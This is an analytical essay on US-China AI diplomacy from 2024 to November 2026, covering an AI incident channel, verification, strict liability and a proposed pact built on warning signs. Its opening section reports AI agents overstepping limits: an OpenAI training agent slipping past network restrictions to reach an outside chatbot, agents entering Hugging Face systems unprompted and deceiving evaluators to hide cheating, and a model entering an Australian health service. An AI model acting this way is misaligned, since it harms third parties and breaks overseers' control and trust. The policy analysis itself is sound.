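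### If OpenAI's agent had reached a Chinese network

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training on a search task found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report for Chinese state television, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. In July it had admitted that other agents had entered some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without any human telling them to. Those agents had also deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI's later security upgrades proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

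OpenAI considered the September incident less serious than the earlier one. But suppose the chatbot had belonged to a Chinese company and the agent had gone on to enter the company's internal systems. Chinese investigators would have seen a connection from a leading American AI company, a method that got around security controls, and perhaps an attempt to hide the intrusion. Investigators usually take it as a sign of intent when people hide what they are doing, but an AI agent can hide its actions without anyone having intended an attack.

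A similar incident has already affected an American ally. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model saw individual patients' records. Australia could give an American company the benefit of the doubt more easily than China could.

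In the imagined Chinese case, speed would matter most at first. A call that needed 48 hours' notice would come almost two days after the run ended. If Washington reported the intrusion before the Chinese company noticed it, that would be good evidence, though not proof, of an accident. Saboteurs rarely report themselves, but one who expected to be caught might call first.

OpenAI could then share a timed record of everything the agent had done on the Chinese network, and the Chinese company could compare it with its own logs. Any actions in those logs that were missing from OpenAI's record would be suspicious. To show that it had not rewritten the record afterwards, OpenAI would need to have sent commitments to its logs out of the building throughout the run. The specialists might also want to see the agent's instructions and training history, which OpenAI would be reluctant to show outside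 a sealed room.

Even perfect logs would not rule out that somebody had designed a task that made an escape likely, or had left a known gap open. If governments accepted "the AI did it" as a full excuse, intelligence agencies could use it as a cover story for their own operations.

One remedy is to make a government liable for damage whether or not it intended any. Space law works this way for satellites that fall to Earth. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to prove intent. It claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule would require the United States to stop the agent, help remove anything it had left behind and pay for the damage. The rule would make the excuse less useful, though it would not deter a government that gained far more from sabotage than it had to pay.

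### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but published no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither provided a way to verify it.

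Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Neither side's account of the summit explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Elmgren and Koh quote a more specific plan from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with discussions likely to start within four to eight weeks.

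It took about four months. According to Fudan University, citing Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators were handling most of the AI agenda. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

The September summit produced the clearest published text. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same substance but uses the term "super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use. The Chinese list uses "AI". The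 two armed forces also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

Officials' descriptions again went beyond what the governments had published. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent said each government would be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

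Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on one American official's description. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the exchange planned for November.

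None of the published passages on AI from 2024 to November 2026 provides for verification or includes a promise not to sabotage. Bessent did not mention verification when he described the military agreement. A channel could help prevent misunderstandings without verification, but a ban on autonomous military action would be very hard to verify, because the same weapon can run with or without a human approving each strike.

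Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings where technical experts share research without negotiating concessions. Such meetings could build this expertise, but they wouldn't require either government to give up anything it valued.

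### Can a pact work without trust?

Nine days before the Washington summit, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could limit dangerous AI development anyway. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, accepts that neither will hold back unless it is confident that the other is holding back too. But they do not need to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither gains from AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

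Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on its own successors, manipulating its evaluations or suddenly using far more computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

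The Economist's September report reached the opposite conclusion, that distrust would prevent cooperation. Asia Times (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. EconoTimes reports a middle position from Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but that distrust could slow it.

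The two governments agreed on the incident channel only weeks after a round of serious accusations, which is evidence against the strongest form of the pessimists' view. The channel is weak evidence for Wagman's proposal, because a government can accept a telephone line without giving up any advantage, and pausing a leading AI project would be much harder.

Some groundwork for shared thresholds exists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese technical framework both set a threshold for advanced systems at around 10^26 calculations. But several of Wagman's warning signs appear only inside a laboratory, where a rival cannot independently observe them, and a jump in computing power can have a commercial explanation.

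The penalties are also uncertain. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. The task force's members review one another's controls and publicly list countries that fall short, which can make foreign banks reluctant to do business there. That gives smaller countries a strong reason to comply. The United States and China are much harder to punish this way, so each would depend largely on threatening the other, for example with new export controls or an end to its own restraint.

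Wagman's approach therefore looks more promising for limits on large training runs than for a ban on sabotage. Inspectors can count chips and check how a data centre uses them, and a country that catches its rival cheating can resume its own training. A victim of sabotage may have to accuse its rival on evidence it cannot publish.
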